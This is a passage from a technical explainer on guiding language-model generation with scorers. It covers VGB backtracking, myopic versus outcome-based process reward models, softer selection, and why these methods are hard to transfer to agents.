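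The benefit was smaller on code. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a test for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Both methods produced only valid tests, and Rohatgi and colleagues checked whether the tests were as varied as they should be. VGB reduced the error in the lengths of the lists from 92 to 70, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and the share of distinct tests.

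Backtracking helped most clearly on the earlier task where the score reflects the value of a choice only one position later. With ten such choices, a sampler that can't go back must choose correctly ten times in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB can delete a wrong symbol as soon as the next score shows the mistake. It found correct outputs in less time than the sampler, and its advantage grew with length.

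### Making a short-sighted rule look ahead

VGB can also compensate for a myopic score. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks any word piece that contains the letter, which always enforces the rule but can lead the model into a phrase it can't finish naturally without an "e".

They made the same rule the score in VGB and multiplied it by a factor α for every position still to be filled. The factor controls how readily the walk goes back. With α = 0.5, if 90% of the generator's probability is on allowed continuations, the forward and backward weights are in a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, and the walk goes forward 64% of the time. If only 5% is on allowed continuations, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.5, and the walk goes back 91% of the time. The score still covers only the letters written so far,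 but a low probability on allowed continuations shows that the phrase is a dead end.

For 32-token sentences, VGB's output received higher coherence scores from GPT-4o-mini than output from blocking alone over a broad range of α. It was also more probable under a larger Qwen model. VGB needed no trained scorer in this test.

### Changing the score

The most direct way to fix a myopic score is to replace it with one that depends on the outcome. Setlur and colleagues (2024) did this by adding a measure of progress to the estimated chance of success. Search with their scorer was more than 8% more accurate than search with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

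Two scorers from earlier sections, GPRM and the one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also link steps to outcomes and improved search. GPRM needs a finished solution from every candidate.

Changing a scorer's target usually requires new training data, and the scorer may then work poorly with another generator. Changing its input can take less work. Puri and colleagues tried four ways of getting one score for a partial solution from the same PRM. Three combined the scores of separate steps by taking the product, the lowest or the last. The fourth gave the PRM the whole partial solution as a single block, which needed no training and worked best as the budget grew.

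Rohatgi and colleagues found a similar effect on the Python task. VGB was more accurate than score-weighted sampling when the scorer's input was the average of the language model's internal states over all tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when the input was only the state at the last token. That state may mostly reflect recent tokens, while backtracking depends on scores that reflect earlier mistakes.

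They also prove that adding a small constant to every score can help when some scores are wrongly close to zero, because it keeps good prefixes from becoming unreachable. If the absolute error of every score is small compared with the generator's overall chance of success, this correction is enough to satisfy the conditions of the second theorem. Setting the constant requires estimating that overall chance, and on a hard problem the permitted error is tiny.

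### Which fault each remedy fixes

The earlier choice between step A (correctness score 0.9, success rate 20%) and step B (0.6 and 70%) shows how softer selection differs from a better score. Suppose the system chooses one step and then continues unaided:

| Way of choosing | With correctness scores | With success scores |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45% | 45% |
| Highest score | 20% | 70% |
| Drawn in proportion to exp(score) | 41% | 51% |

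Softer selection samples according to the scores instead of always taking the highest. It recovers most of the loss when the scorer estimates the wrong quantity, though it still does worse than ignoring the scores, and it gives up most of the gain when the scorer estimates the right one. It makes most sense when the scorer estimates the right quantity with large errors, and when the search keeps enough prefixes that a good one can survive without ranking first.

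Backtracking with an exact final check can correct both faults, because the check eventually overrides the intermediate scores. In this example, repeated sampling can also correct them, and it needs only about two attempts on average. Backtracking's extra moves are worthwhile when complete attempts almost never succeed, as with the sentence that avoids "e", or when someone needs a representative set of outputs.

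None of these tests covers a long trajectory. Maximin search was tested only on mathematics and stopped at 30 steps or 2,048 tokens. Puri and colleagues tested generators with at most 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. The VGB experiments produced outputs of at most 50 symbols.

The methods would also be hard to transfer to agents. FLARE replans after every move but never has to undo a real action. VGB, however, may delete and rewrite the same step dozens of times, and maximin search and particle filtering continue the same prefix in several directions at once. A software agent can't do either if its container can't return to an earlier state. For an agent on a live website, a better score is the only one of the three remedies that remains practical.
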